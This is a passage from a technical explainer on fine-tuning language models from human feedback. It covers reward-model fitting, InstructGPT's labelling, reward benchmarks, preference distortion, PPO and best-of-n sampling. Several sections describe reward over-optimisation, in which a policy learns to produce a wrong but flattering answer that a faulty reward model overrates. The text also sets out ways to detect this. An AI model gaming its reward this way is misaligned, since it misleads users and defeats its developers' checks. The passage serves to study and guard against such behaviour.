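These are Zhu and colleagues' average accuracies in per cent, for LLaMA-2-7B on medicine and Qwen2.5-7B on maths. DFT's failure on medical questions depends on the amount of data, since it beats SFT with 100,000 examples. The size of the failure is also uncertain, because a second table in the paper gives 26.0 for what appears to be the same DFT run with 10,000 examples. Anchored SFT has the best average in all four columns, though DFT was slightly ahead on maths with 30,000 examples. Anchoring raised memory use from 39 to 88 gigabytes because it keeps a second model in memory. A version that trains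 only a small set of added parameters used 41 gigabytes but was somewhat less accurate.

The theory in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* does not fully explain the experimental results. Zhu and colleagues prove that DFT gives a tighter lower bound on expected reward than SFT. They then use final accuracy as a proxy for tightness and argue that the results support their framework, but DFT's lower accuracy on the small medical set contradicts that argument. A developer can treat DFT as a way to discount surprising tokens. It is worth trying when the base model is already competent and the data are noisy, but not when the demonstrations are meant to teach new facts.

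### Detecting failure

The training loss cannot reveal errors in the demonstrations, because it falls as the model learns to copy them, errors included. Loss on held-out demonstrations from the same source has the same weakness. A developer needs a check that does not depend on that source, such as recomputing a sample of the answers or having an expert read them. The check should be applied to both the demonstrations and the trained model's output. Similar mistakes at similar rates in both suggest copying. Mistakes that become more frequent towards the end of long responses suggest that the model's own earlier errors are leading it astray. In training the model continues a demonstrator's text, but in use it continues its own, so an early slip may put it in a situation that no demonstration covers. *Why do we need RLHF?*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, links some hallucination to this shift.

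Lost diversity is easy to miss because average accuracy may rise while it happens. Most datasets contain one demonstration per prompt, and after enough passes the loss is lowest when the model gives only that response. Sampling perhaps sixteen responses to each of a few hundred held-out prompts, before and after training, will reveal the problem. If average accuracy has risen but fewer prompts have a correct response among the sixteen, the model has become narrower. Accuracy on difficult tasks also needs to be checked separately. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, SFT raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy from 21.3 to 23.6 per cent but lowered its accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems from 6.7 to 2.5 per cent.

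Failures are hardest to notice when the bad responses are rare under the starting model. SFT makes these responses less likely only by making others more likely, and early in training it may make them more likely too. In the example, the first step raises the probability of D from 0.0100 to 0.0105, although no demonstrator gave it. A few hundred ordinary samples would contain only a handful of such answers. Tracking the log-probabilities of a prewritten set of known bad responses throughout training, including flattering and plausible ones, is more reliable than sampling. If these rise, more demonstrations of the same kind may not bring them down quickly, because the SFT loss has no term that singles out a response as bad.

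## Fitting a reward model to comparisons

A demonstration is evidence about only one response. The comparisons used in RLHF also give evidence about bad responses, and a reward model fitted to them assigns each response a single number.

### From labels to scores

The developer first samples two or more responses to each prompt, usually from the SFT model, and asks people to choose between them. Turning the choices into scores requires an assumption about how choices depend on quality. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, under which response $y$ beats response $y'$ with probability

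$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

When two responses have equal rewards, each wins half the time. Raters choose the better response 73 per cent of the time when the rewards differ by 1, 88 per cent when they differ by 2, and 95 per cent when they differ by 3. Under this model, raters can therefore make mistakes, and they make more of them when two responses are close in quality.

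The developer then chooses the network's parameters $\phi$ to minimise

$$\mathcal L(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $y_w$ is the response the rater preferred and $y_l$ the one the rater rejected. This is logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, applied to a difference of scores. Each label pushes the preferred score up and the rejected score down by $\sigma(r_\phi(x,y_l) - r_\phi(x,y_w))$, which is the probability that the current model gives to the opposite choice. A label that the model already expected therefore changes little. Finally, the developer checks the scores on comparisons kept out of the fit.

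In the running example, suppose raters choose according to the true utilities. A (correct and explained) beats B (correct without working) in 73 per cent of comparisons and C (wrong) in 88 per cent. The fit converts each win rate $w$ into a difference of scores, $\log(w/(1-w))$. This gives 1 for A over B and 2 for A over C, which are the true differences in $u$. Subtracting them puts B one point above C, although raters never compared the two. If they did, B should win about 73 per cent of the time, and a very different figure would mean that no single set of scores fits the labels.

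The comparisons determine the scores for each prompt's responses only up to an added constant. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 predict the same choices as scores of 12, 11 and 10, so we cannot tell from the labels whether the responses to a prompt are all good or all bad. The constant does not affect the optimal policy, but developers should be wary of comparing scores across prompts, for instance to find the questions that the language model answers badly. The data do not determine those differences, which depend on how the reward model happens to generalise.

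The raters' error rate sets the scale of the scores. If the same raters became more careful and A beat B in 88 per cent of comparisons, the fitted gap between their scores would double, even though neither response had changed.

Estimates from real data also have sampling error. If 100 raters compare A with B and 73 prefer A, the estimated gap is 0.99 with a standard error of 0.23, so the true gap could easily be anywhere from 0.55 to 1.44. The error is much larger for rare responses. Of 1,000 pairs sampled from the reference policy, only about 20 would contain D (wrong but flattering), and about ten of those would compare it with C. Even if raters prefer C to D as often as the utilities imply, D has roughly a one in ten chance of winning at least half of those ten comparisons.

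### InstructGPT's comparisons

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions, is the best-known early use of this procedure on a wide range of tasks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and had them compare responses to 33,000 prompts. Some prompts came from the contractors and the rest from customers trying out earlier versions of the model. Most of the responses came from SFT models.

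The contractors ranked between four and nine responses at a time. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, so each prompt supplied between 6 and 36, and the whole dataset must have held between 200,000 and 1.2 million. The comparisons within a ranking reuse the same responses. When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons together, each response could appear in up to eight separate updates, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass. They solved this by putting all the comparisons for a prompt into one update, which also let the network process each response only once.

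The reward model had 6 billion parameters, even when the policy had 175 billion, because training larger reward models could be unstable. Ouyang and colleagues set the free constant by shifting the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero.

Two contractors who labelled the same pair agreed 72.6 per cent of the time. This puts the highest accuracy a reward model could reach between 72.6 and 83.6 per cent, depending on how the disagreement was spread across pairs. A perfect model would always predict the choice that most contractors would make. If the contractors were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the others, it would match a randomly chosen contractor 72.6 per cent of the time. If they split in the same proportion on every pair, it would match 83.6 per cent of the time. InstructGPT's reward models predicted 72.4 per cent of the choices of the contractors whose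 labels they were trained on, so they might have been close to the limit or more than ten points below it.

Labelling the same pairs several times would narrow this range, but OpenAI collected only one label for most comparisons to save money. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier project on summaries, taking the majority choice of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 per cent. Agreement ranged from about 65 per cent for the least proficient labellers on the hardest comparisons to about 85 per cent for the best labellers on the easiest. The researchers agreed with one another about 95 per cent of the time when they had discussed the comparisons, which suggests that much of the disagreement came from careless reading or different ideas of the task. But the researchers' attempts to filter out poor labels generally made the reward model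 less accurate.

### Testing a reward model before using it

The simplest test is accuracy on held-out comparisons, the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the preferred response the higher score. Developers should also test the model on comparisons made by people whose judgements were not used in training. Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups and trained on four. Accuracy was 72.4 per cent for contractors in the training groups and 69.6 per cent for those in the fifth. The reward model had therefore learned more than the habits of particular contractors, though all the contractors had passed the same screening test and worked from the same instructions.

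Held-out accuracy can fail to reveal a serious fault in a reward model when bad responses are rare. In the running example, the true utility predicts only 78.0 per cent of the raters' choices between different responses sampled from the reference policy, because the raters are noisy. A reward that orders A, B and C correctly but puts D, the worst response, above all of them still predicts 76.0 per cent. A test on 1,000 pairs has a standard error of 1.3 points, so a developer could easily miss the difference. If the policy is later trained on this reward, D will no longer be rare. Writing bad responses on purpose and checking their scores is a much better test for this fault than adding more ordinary pairs.

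Public benchmarks use deliberately chosen responses of this kind. *RewardBench* (2024) tests whether a reward model gives the better of two responses a higher score on chat, reasoning and safety. Reward models soon did well on it, but *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF. Other benchmarks test for narrower faults. According to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), RM-Bench tests whether a reward model is sensitive to small changes in content and resistant to differences in style, and AceMath-RewardBench tests whether it can identify correct solutions to maths problems.

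*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts, about 70 per cent of them unpublished questions from real users. The reward model must usually find one good response among four, so guessing scores 25 per cent instead of 50. The benchmark covers factual accuracy, precise instructions, maths, safety and staying on topic. A further subset, Ties, contains questions with several equally right answers. If the prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, the reward model should score "red" and "green" about the same and both well above a wrong answer. The best model at publication averaged 84.1 per cent, but scored only 66.3 per cent on precise instructions such as avoiding a particular letter. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) used every subset except Ties to test language models as judges.

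Malik and colleagues then tested whether benchmark scores predict how well reward models work in use. They used each of 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses from the same language model, a procedure called best-of-N sampling. The quality of the chosen responses correlated with the benchmark score at 0.87. In PPO training, which they tried with 17 reward models, the benchmark predicted results much less well. Very weak reward models gave poor results, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 trained policies of about the same quality. Some high-scoring reward models barely improved the policy. These had usually started from a different model than the policy had, or had been trained on a different set of prompts. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a top reward model to their own base model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

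The same experiments contradict the older rule of thumb that reward models should be trained for only one pass over the data. Developers have usually followed this rule to avoid the overfitting that Ouyang and colleagues saw. Eight of the eighteen best reward models that Malik and colleagues trained were trained for two passes.

### When an accurate reward model teaches slowly

The gap between best-of-N sampling and PPO arises partly because they use the scores differently. Best-of-N uses only their order, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best one for it. PPO's policy gradient depends on the advantages, which are all close to zero if the responses the policy is likely to produce have nearly the same score.

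Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, relate training time to the reward variance, which is the variance of the scores of the policy's own responses to a prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. This holds for the true reward as well as the one used in training. In a softmax policy, low variance makes the gradient small and also makes the higher derivatives small, so the gradient cannot grow quickly once training has begun.

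The running example shows the effect with three rewards that each range from −1 to 2. The last column gives the expected utility after one exact policy-gradient step of size 1 from the reference policy, whose expected utility is 0.69.

| Reward | A | B | C | D | Pairs in the right order | Variance | Expected utility after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True utility | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 6 of 6 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
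| Squeezed | 2 | 1.9 | 1.8 | −1 | 6 of 6 | 0.09 | 0.71 |
| Coarse | 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 3 of 6 | 1.44 | 0.93 |

The squeezed reward has perfect accuracy, but almost all of its range separates D from the others, and the policy hardly ever produces D. The coarse reward gives the same score to flattery and to a correct answer with no working, yet it does better than the true utility for one step because it pushes the policy so hard towards A. GRPO, which divides the scores for each prompt by their standard deviation, would fix the squeezed reward here, because most groups of eight samples contain no D, and in those groups the rescaled scores of A, B and C match those from the true utility. With a real reward model, the same division would also magnify any noise in the small differences.

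Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. They used an existing high-quality reward model as the "true" reward so that they could measure it. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and a stored dataset, and made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between the true rewards of different responses while keeping their order.

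| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Accuracy on stored responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's own responses | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half and half | 0.56 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on stored responses | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward with smaller gaps | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass of training, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with the variance, −0.51 with accuracy on stored responses, and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. For the first couple of passes, training on one of the imperfect reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself.

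The correlations come from six reward models, one of which was designed to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation does not mean that accuracy is generally harmful. In a separate test with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score but not in the true reward, because it was inaccurate. The mathematical results that compare reward models assume exact gradients and, as in the running example, a separate adjustable number for every response.

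The most important finding in practice is that accuracy and spread both depend on the policy. Of the five reward models, the one trained on stored responses did best on stored pairs but worst on the responses it would have to score. Before training, a developer should sample perhaps ten responses to each of a few hundred prompts from the policy itself, have people label some of the pairs, and measure accuracy and spread on those. A reward model that passes this test with one policy may need retesting with the next.

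### Whose preferences the labels record

All these tests treat the labels as noisy readings of one utility. Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT's labels came from contractors who were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia. OpenAI's researchers wrote the contractors' instructions and settled doubtful cases, and the prompts came from customers on a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees. The instructions changed, so contractors put helpfulness to the user first when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The reward model therefore learned a somewhat different standard from the one OpenAI used to judge the result. Ouyang and colleagues also suspect that InstructGPT hedges on simple questions because they asked labellers to reward humility.

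Evaluating the trained policy with the same labellers would not reveal such problems. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) calls this practice "perilous" because it shows only that training has satisfied the labellers, whose judgements may not capture what the researchers care about. In that project, the researchers and the hired labellers chose the same summary out of four only 46 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance.

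Disagreement between people causes a further problem, even if every label is sincere and the dataset is unlimited. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study a population in which each person has their own utilities, between 0 and 1, and compares responses according to their own Bradley–Terry model. A person with utilities $u_i$ prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma(\kappa\,(u_i(y) - u_i(y')))$. The parameter $\kappa$ (β in the paper) sets how reliably people choose the response they like better. When $\kappa$ is large, they almost always do, even if the difference in utility is small.

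Suppose $\kappa = 10$, and people disagree about two responses, P and Q.

| Group | Utility of P | Utility of Q | Chance of choosing P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of users | 0.8 | 0.5 | 95.3% |
| 40% of users | 0 | 1 | 0.005% |
| Everyone | 0.48 | 0.70 | 57.2% |

P wins 57 per cent of comparisons, so a reward model scores it 0.29 above Q, even though Q's average utility is much higher. The minority who prefer Q care more than three times as much as the majority, but choices that are already 95 per cent reliable can hardly become more so, and the labels barely reflect the stronger preference. More data would only make the estimate of 57 per cent more precise. If the initial policy chose P and Q equally often, the optimal policy at $\beta = 0.1$ would choose P 95 per cent of the time, and average utility would fall from 0.59 to 0.49.

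This reversal happens only when raters are fairly decisive. When their choices are noisier, strong preferences produce noticeably more consistent votes than weak ones, and in this example Q wins if $\kappa$ is below about 5.3.

With more than two responses, the reward model ranks them by Borda score. In voting theory, this is the share of contests a candidate wins against opponents drawn from a fixed distribution. Here the opponents are the responses the developer chose to include in the comparisons, so a different choice can change the ranking even if nobody's opinion has changed.

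A developer can look for disagreement between labellers by having some pairs labelled twice, either by two people or by the same person. In the P and Q example, two randomly chosen people would agree only 51 per cent of the time, which looks like random noise. But a person who saw the same pair again, without remembering their first choice, would repeat it about 95 per cent of the time. A large gap between the two figures suggests that the labellers want different things.

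### How much utility disagreement can cost

Gölz and colleagues measure the damage by distortion. They divide the highest average utility any policy could achieve by the average utility of the policy a method produces, and take the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 would mean the method always finds the best policy. In the P and Q example, a method that chooses P has a ratio of 0.70/0.48, or 1.46, but some other populations give higher ratios.

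If each person labels only one pair, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

when there are many possible responses. At $\kappa = 10$ this is 5.0. To see why, suppose 4.8 per cent of people value one special response at 1 and everything else at 0, while the others value the special response at 0 and everything else at 0.01. Every pair of responses then splits the population evenly, so the labels contain no trace of the special response, which has five times the average utility of any other. The formula is the slope of the logistic curve at zero divided by its average slope between 0 and $\kappa$. In other words, it measures how much more a weak preference can count, per unit of utility, than a strong one.

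Gölz and colleagues compare this limit with the distortion of RLHF, DPO and a less common method, Nash learning from human feedback. Nash learning looks for a policy whose responses win, on average, at least half of their comparisons against those of any other permitted policy, without fitting a score to individual responses. This policy is the equilibrium of a game in which two players each choose a policy and the payoff is the margin of victory.

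| Method | Free to choose any policy | At $\kappa = 10$ | Limited to policies near the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | At least about $\kappa$, at most of order $\kappa^2$ | Between 8.0 and 25 | Can grow exponentially with $\kappa$ |
| Nash learning | About $\kappa/2$ | 5.0 | About $\kappa/2$ |

DPO shares a row with RLHF because the two have the same optimal policy in this analysis. Nash learning reaches the lower limit exactly, whatever the reference policy and however far the policy may move from it. RLHF has no finite bound for some ways of choosing which pairs people compare.

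The exponential result depends on a mismatch between the responses that people compare and the responses that the policy can give. Suppose there are three responses, E, F and G, again with $\kappa = 10$. For 99 per cent of people, E is worth 0.1, F is worth 0 and G is worth 1. For the other 1 per cent, F is worth 1 and E and G are worth 0. G wins almost every comparison, but F beats G 1.0 per cent of the time, because of the minority who prefer it, and E beats G only 0.5 per cent of the time. If G appears in the comparisons a hundred times as often as E or F, the reward model places F above E, because almost all the data on E and F comes from comparisons with G. Suppose also that the reference policy hardly ever produces G, and the limit on divergence stops the trained policy from producing it much more often. RLHF then picks F over E, which gives an average utility of 0.01 instead of 0.099.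 Nash learning would pick E, which beats F 72 per cent of the time.

These are worst cases, and Gölz and colleagues do not claim that ordinary training loses this much. They assume a single prompt, unlimited comparisons, the same $\kappa$ for everybody and a policy that can take any form the limit allows. The exponential result also requires the compared responses to come from a very different distribution than the reference policy's, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two distributions match. They suggest that a realistic $\kappa$ might be 4.6, which would mean that a person picks the worst possible response over the best in 1% of comparisons. Nash learning would then guarantee a distortion of at most 2.34. At that $\kappa$, Q would narrowly beat P in the earlier example, and RLHF would make the right choice.

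The definition also assumes that different people's utilities can be added together and that the zero point is meaningful. If we halve all the utilities in the P and Q example, add 0.5 and double $\kappa$, every choice keeps the same probability, but the average utilities become 0.74 and 0.85 and the ratio falls from 1.46 to 1.15. We could not learn from any set of comparisons which version is true. This change does not affect the ordering of P and Q by average utility, so the basic complaint against RLHF still holds, but the size of a distortion deserves less weight.

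### Possible remedies

The most direct remedy is to ask people how strongly they prefer a response. If both groups in the P and Q example reported their differences honestly, the average would favour Q by 0.22. But raters share no scale, which is the problem comparisons were meant to avoid, and a rater who exaggerates gains influence. Inferring strength from repeated choices does not work when people are decisive. At $\kappa = 10$, a member of the minority would choose P about once in 22,000 attempts, so a developer would see only votes for Q from that person and could not tell how large the preference was.

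A developer can instead fit a separate reward model to each group and then combine them. Gölz and colleagues list several versions, including some that discover the groups from the labels and some that maximise the utility of the worst-off group. With the true utilities, maximising the worst-off group's utility would give P 38 per cent of the time and Q 62 per cent, and both groups would have an expected utility of 0.62. Group models work only if the developer knows who gave which label and has several labels from each person. Each group's reward model also still has a free constant, so it does not show how well off the group is, and finding the worst-off group requires an extra assumption about where each group's zero lies. Someone must also decide how much weight each group should have, whereas fitting an ordinary reward model implicitly weights groups by how many labels they gave.

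Nash learning needs neither groups nor ratings, and it has the best guarantee of the methods that Gölz and colleagues analyse. It would still choose P in the two-response example, because it uses only comparisons and P wins most of them. It does protect against the distortions that arise when one score has to summarise how a response compares with many different alternatives.

It also gives up having a score for each response. A reward model can score eight responses with eight runs of the network, but comparing every pair takes 28 judgements. The usual algorithms train the policy by comparing its responses with each other or with those of changing opponents, so they need fresh responses throughout training. The developer also loses a simple measure of progress, since a policy that wins half its comparisons against an equally good opponent may be improving or standing still. These drawbacks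 are hard to justify for a product whose users mostly want the same thing. They are easier to accept when repeated labels show that individuals judge consistently but disagree with each other, and when the responses they compared differ from those the policy will give.

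## Optimising against a learned reward and deciding when to stop

Once a developer has a reward model, they train the policy to score well on it, usually with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. The developer must also decide how long to train, because a policy trained for long enough tends to find responses that the reward model overrates.

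### One step of PPO

The basic policy gradient needs new samples for every update. Making several updates from the same samples is cheaper, but according to Schulman and colleagues it often changes the policy so much that performance collapses. PPO makes this reuse safer by removing the incentive to move far from the policy that produced the samples. For a language model, one step goes like this:

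1. **Sample.** Freeze a copy of the current policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and use it to answer a batch of prompts.
2. **Score.** Run the reward model on each complete response to get one number, which counts as a reward for the last token.
3. **Subtract the KL penalty.** At every token, subtract $\beta\log(\pi_{\text{old}}/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for that token. Over the whole response, these charges add up to the KL term introduced earlier.
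4. **Estimate the advantage.** A second network, the value network $V$, predicts from an unfinished response how much reward is still to come. The surprise at token $t$ is $\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, where $s_t$ is the text so far. The advantage is $\hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\delta_{t+2} + \cdots$, if later rewards count as much as earlier ones.
5. **Take a clipped update.** Make several passes over the batch, adjusting the policy to raise

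$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how much the estimate relies on the value network. At $\lambda = 1$, the sum reduces to the reward received from that token on minus the network's prediction. This estimate is unbiased but noisy. A smaller $\lambda$ reduces the noise but adds bias from the value network's errors.

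Clipping applies to the ratio $\rho_t$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by 20 per cent if its advantage is positive, or fallen by 20 per cent if its advantage is negative. If an update has moved a token's probability in the wrong direction, the minimum keeps the full gradient, so later passes can correct it. Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 with no limit.

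The KL penalty is still needed alongside clipping, because clipping only limits movement away from $\pi_{\text{old}}$, which the algorithm replaces at every step. A response whose probability rose by 20 per cent in each batch would go from 0.01 to 0.66 in 23 batches. Only the KL penalty, weighted by $\beta$, pulls the policy back towards the reference policy. Suppose training has raised the probability of D, the wrong but flattering answer in the running example, from 0.01 to 0.05, and the reward model gives D a score of 4. At $\beta = 1$ the penalty is log 5, or 1.61, and D's net reward is 2.39. At $\beta = 3$ the penalty is 4.83 and the net reward is negative.

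Ouyang and colleagues used PPO in this way to train InstructGPT in 2022, on 31,000 customer prompts that needed no labels. Their labellers preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, InstructGPT won 85 per cent of comparisons, or 71 per cent when GPT-3's prompt began with examples of instruction following. Part of this gain came from SFT, so InstructGPT's 73 per cent win rate against the 175-billion-parameter SFT model is a better measure of what the reward model and PPO added. PPO also made the model worse at some public tests of reading comprehension and translation, but mixing ordinary pretraining updates into the training recovered most of the loss.

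### Best-of-n sampling

In best-of-$n$ sampling, a developer generates $n$ responses and gives the user the one that the reward model scores highest, without training the policy. The developer has no value network, clipping or learning rate to tune, but every answer takes as much computation as $n$ answers. PPO does its extra computation once, during training, when it needs the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the value network together.

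Choosing the best of $n$ also moves the distribution of responses away from the reference policy. If no two responses tie, the KL divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

which is 1.8 for $n = 16$ and 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$. The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. The divergence grows so slowly with $n$ that best-of-n stays fairly close to the reference policy at any affordable cost. It can still favour responses that the reward model overrates.

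### Learned reward up, utility down

Suppose the reward model in the running example scores A, B and C correctly but gives D a score of 4 instead of −1. This error is plausible because few comparisons contain D. The table shows the exact optimal policy for this learned reward as the penalty weakens. The last column shows the share of comparisons the policy would win against the reference policy if raters chose according to the true utilities.

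| $\beta$ | Probability of D | KL divergence | Learned reward | True utility | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.01 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 50.0% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 1.17 | 0.94 | 55.2% |
| 1.5 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 1.35 | 0.99 | 56.2% |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 1.79 | 0.97 | 56.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 2.83 | 3.30 | −0.13 | 34.9% |

This is over-optimisation. Utility rises at first because most of the probability that C loses goes to A, while D is still rare. But D's probability relative to A's is $0.05 \times \exp(2/\beta)$, which grows without limit as $\beta$ falls, and D overtakes A at about $\beta = 0.67$. Utility peaks at 1.00, near $\beta = 1.25$. The learned reward keeps rising all the way down the table, with nothing to mark that peak.

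Best-of-n reaches a higher peak than the penalised policy here. With the same faulty scores, its expected utility is 1.43 at $n = 4$, 1.62 at $n = 9$ and 0.58 at $n = 64$. It does better because it uses only the order of the scores, so an inflated score of 4 does no more damage than a score of 2.1 would. It eventually fails for the same reason as PPO, since 64 samples contain at least one D almost half the time.

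### Gao, Schulman and Hilton's curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall in real language models. Asking people to judge hundreds of policies would have been too expensive, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard instead. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest for validation. Then they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by PPO and by best-of-n, and tracked the gold score.

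They fitted the gain in gold score, $G$, as a function of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

$$G_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad G_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ differ between the two formulas. Roughly, $a$ is how fast the gold score improves at first and $b$ is how quickly the improvement wears off. Setting the derivative to zero shows how far a developer can optimise before the gold score starts to fall. Under the best-of-n formula, the gain peaks at $d = a/2b$ and falls back to zero at four times the KL divergence of the peak. Under the PPO formula, it peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and falls back to zero at about 7.4 times the divergence of the peak. The PPO formula cannot hold near $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then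 predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

Larger proxy reward models gave higher peak gold scores, with coefficients that changed smoothly with size. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Using four times as many labels improved results, but making four passes over the same labels did not. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller one because it started from a higher level, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same divergence.

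PPO needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same scores, so the divergence that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

Gao and colleagues explain the two coefficients by two kinds of error. In the first, the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. Selecting high scores selects partly for noise, and the share of the improvement that is real equals the variance of the true reward divided by the variance of the proxy. This noise makes the true reward rise more slowly than the scores but never makes it fall. The true reward falls only if the proxy is wrong in a different way about the responses that optimisation favours. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the comparisons, the reward model learns to prefer length, and the policy may then write answers longer than any in the comparisons.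 The overrated D is an error of this second kind.

The experiment measures the gap between a proxy and the gold model that supplied its labels, but not the gap between those labels and what people want, which the researchers name as its main limitation. The proxies also came from the same family of models as the gold model, so both may have made errors that a human judge would not.

### What later work has added

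Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the gain over the reference policy cannot exceed

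$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the fraction of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The bound combines two limits. A policy that moves a distance of $K$ can raise the average of a normal variable by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. And $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, so the labels can do no more than identify the best of those, which is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2M)}$ above average when all are relevant.

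With $p = 1$ for simplicity, 10,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 4.45$\sigma$, and increasing the divergence beyond 9.9 nats does not raise this bound. With 100,000 comparisons, the figures are 4.94$\sigma$ and 12.2 nats. Ten times as many comparisons therefore raise the bound by 11 per cent.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score over a range of $n$. For the smallest proxy, a line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in these peaks, against 80.3 per cent for $\sqrt M$ and 57.1 per cent for $M$. But a line in $\log M$ explained 99.0 per cent, and it fitted slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ when the labels were noisy. For the larger proxies, $\sqrt{\log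 M}$ fitted slightly better. The data are therefore stronger evidence for steeply diminishing returns than for the exact formula.

The rule is less useful for deciding when to stop. Nobody knows $p$ for a real set of prompts, so a developer learns only that the allowance grows by about 2.3 nats with each tenfold increase in data. The theory also doesn't predict that the true reward will eventually fall. The proxy in its proof is the best possible estimate of the true reward given the labels, and a policy that maximises such an estimate loses nothing, on average, from further optimisation. The warning about over-optimisation comes from earlier experiments like Gao's. Aouad and colleagues leave human labels and policy training to future work. They note that researchers have found the same rise and fall in methods without a separate reward model, such as DPO.

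### Choosing a stopping point from fresh labels

During training, a developer can watch the learned reward and the KL divergence, but the table shows both rising steadily past the best point, so only new judgements can locate it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises checking the final system with held-out human judgements and adversarial prompts because a high reward-model score is not enough. The same check works better during training, when the developer can still choose between policies.

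The developer saves several checkpoints, or trains at several values of $\beta$, and samples responses to prompts not used in training. People who did not label the training data then compare each checkpoint's responses with the reference policy's, without knowing which is which. In the running example, they would produce the win rates in the last column of the table. With 1,000 comparisons per checkpoint, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. That is not precise enough to separate $\beta = 1.5$ from $\beta = 1$, but choosing the wrong one would lose only 0.02 in utility. It is easily precise enough to reject $\beta = 0.5$, which has by far the highest learned reward.

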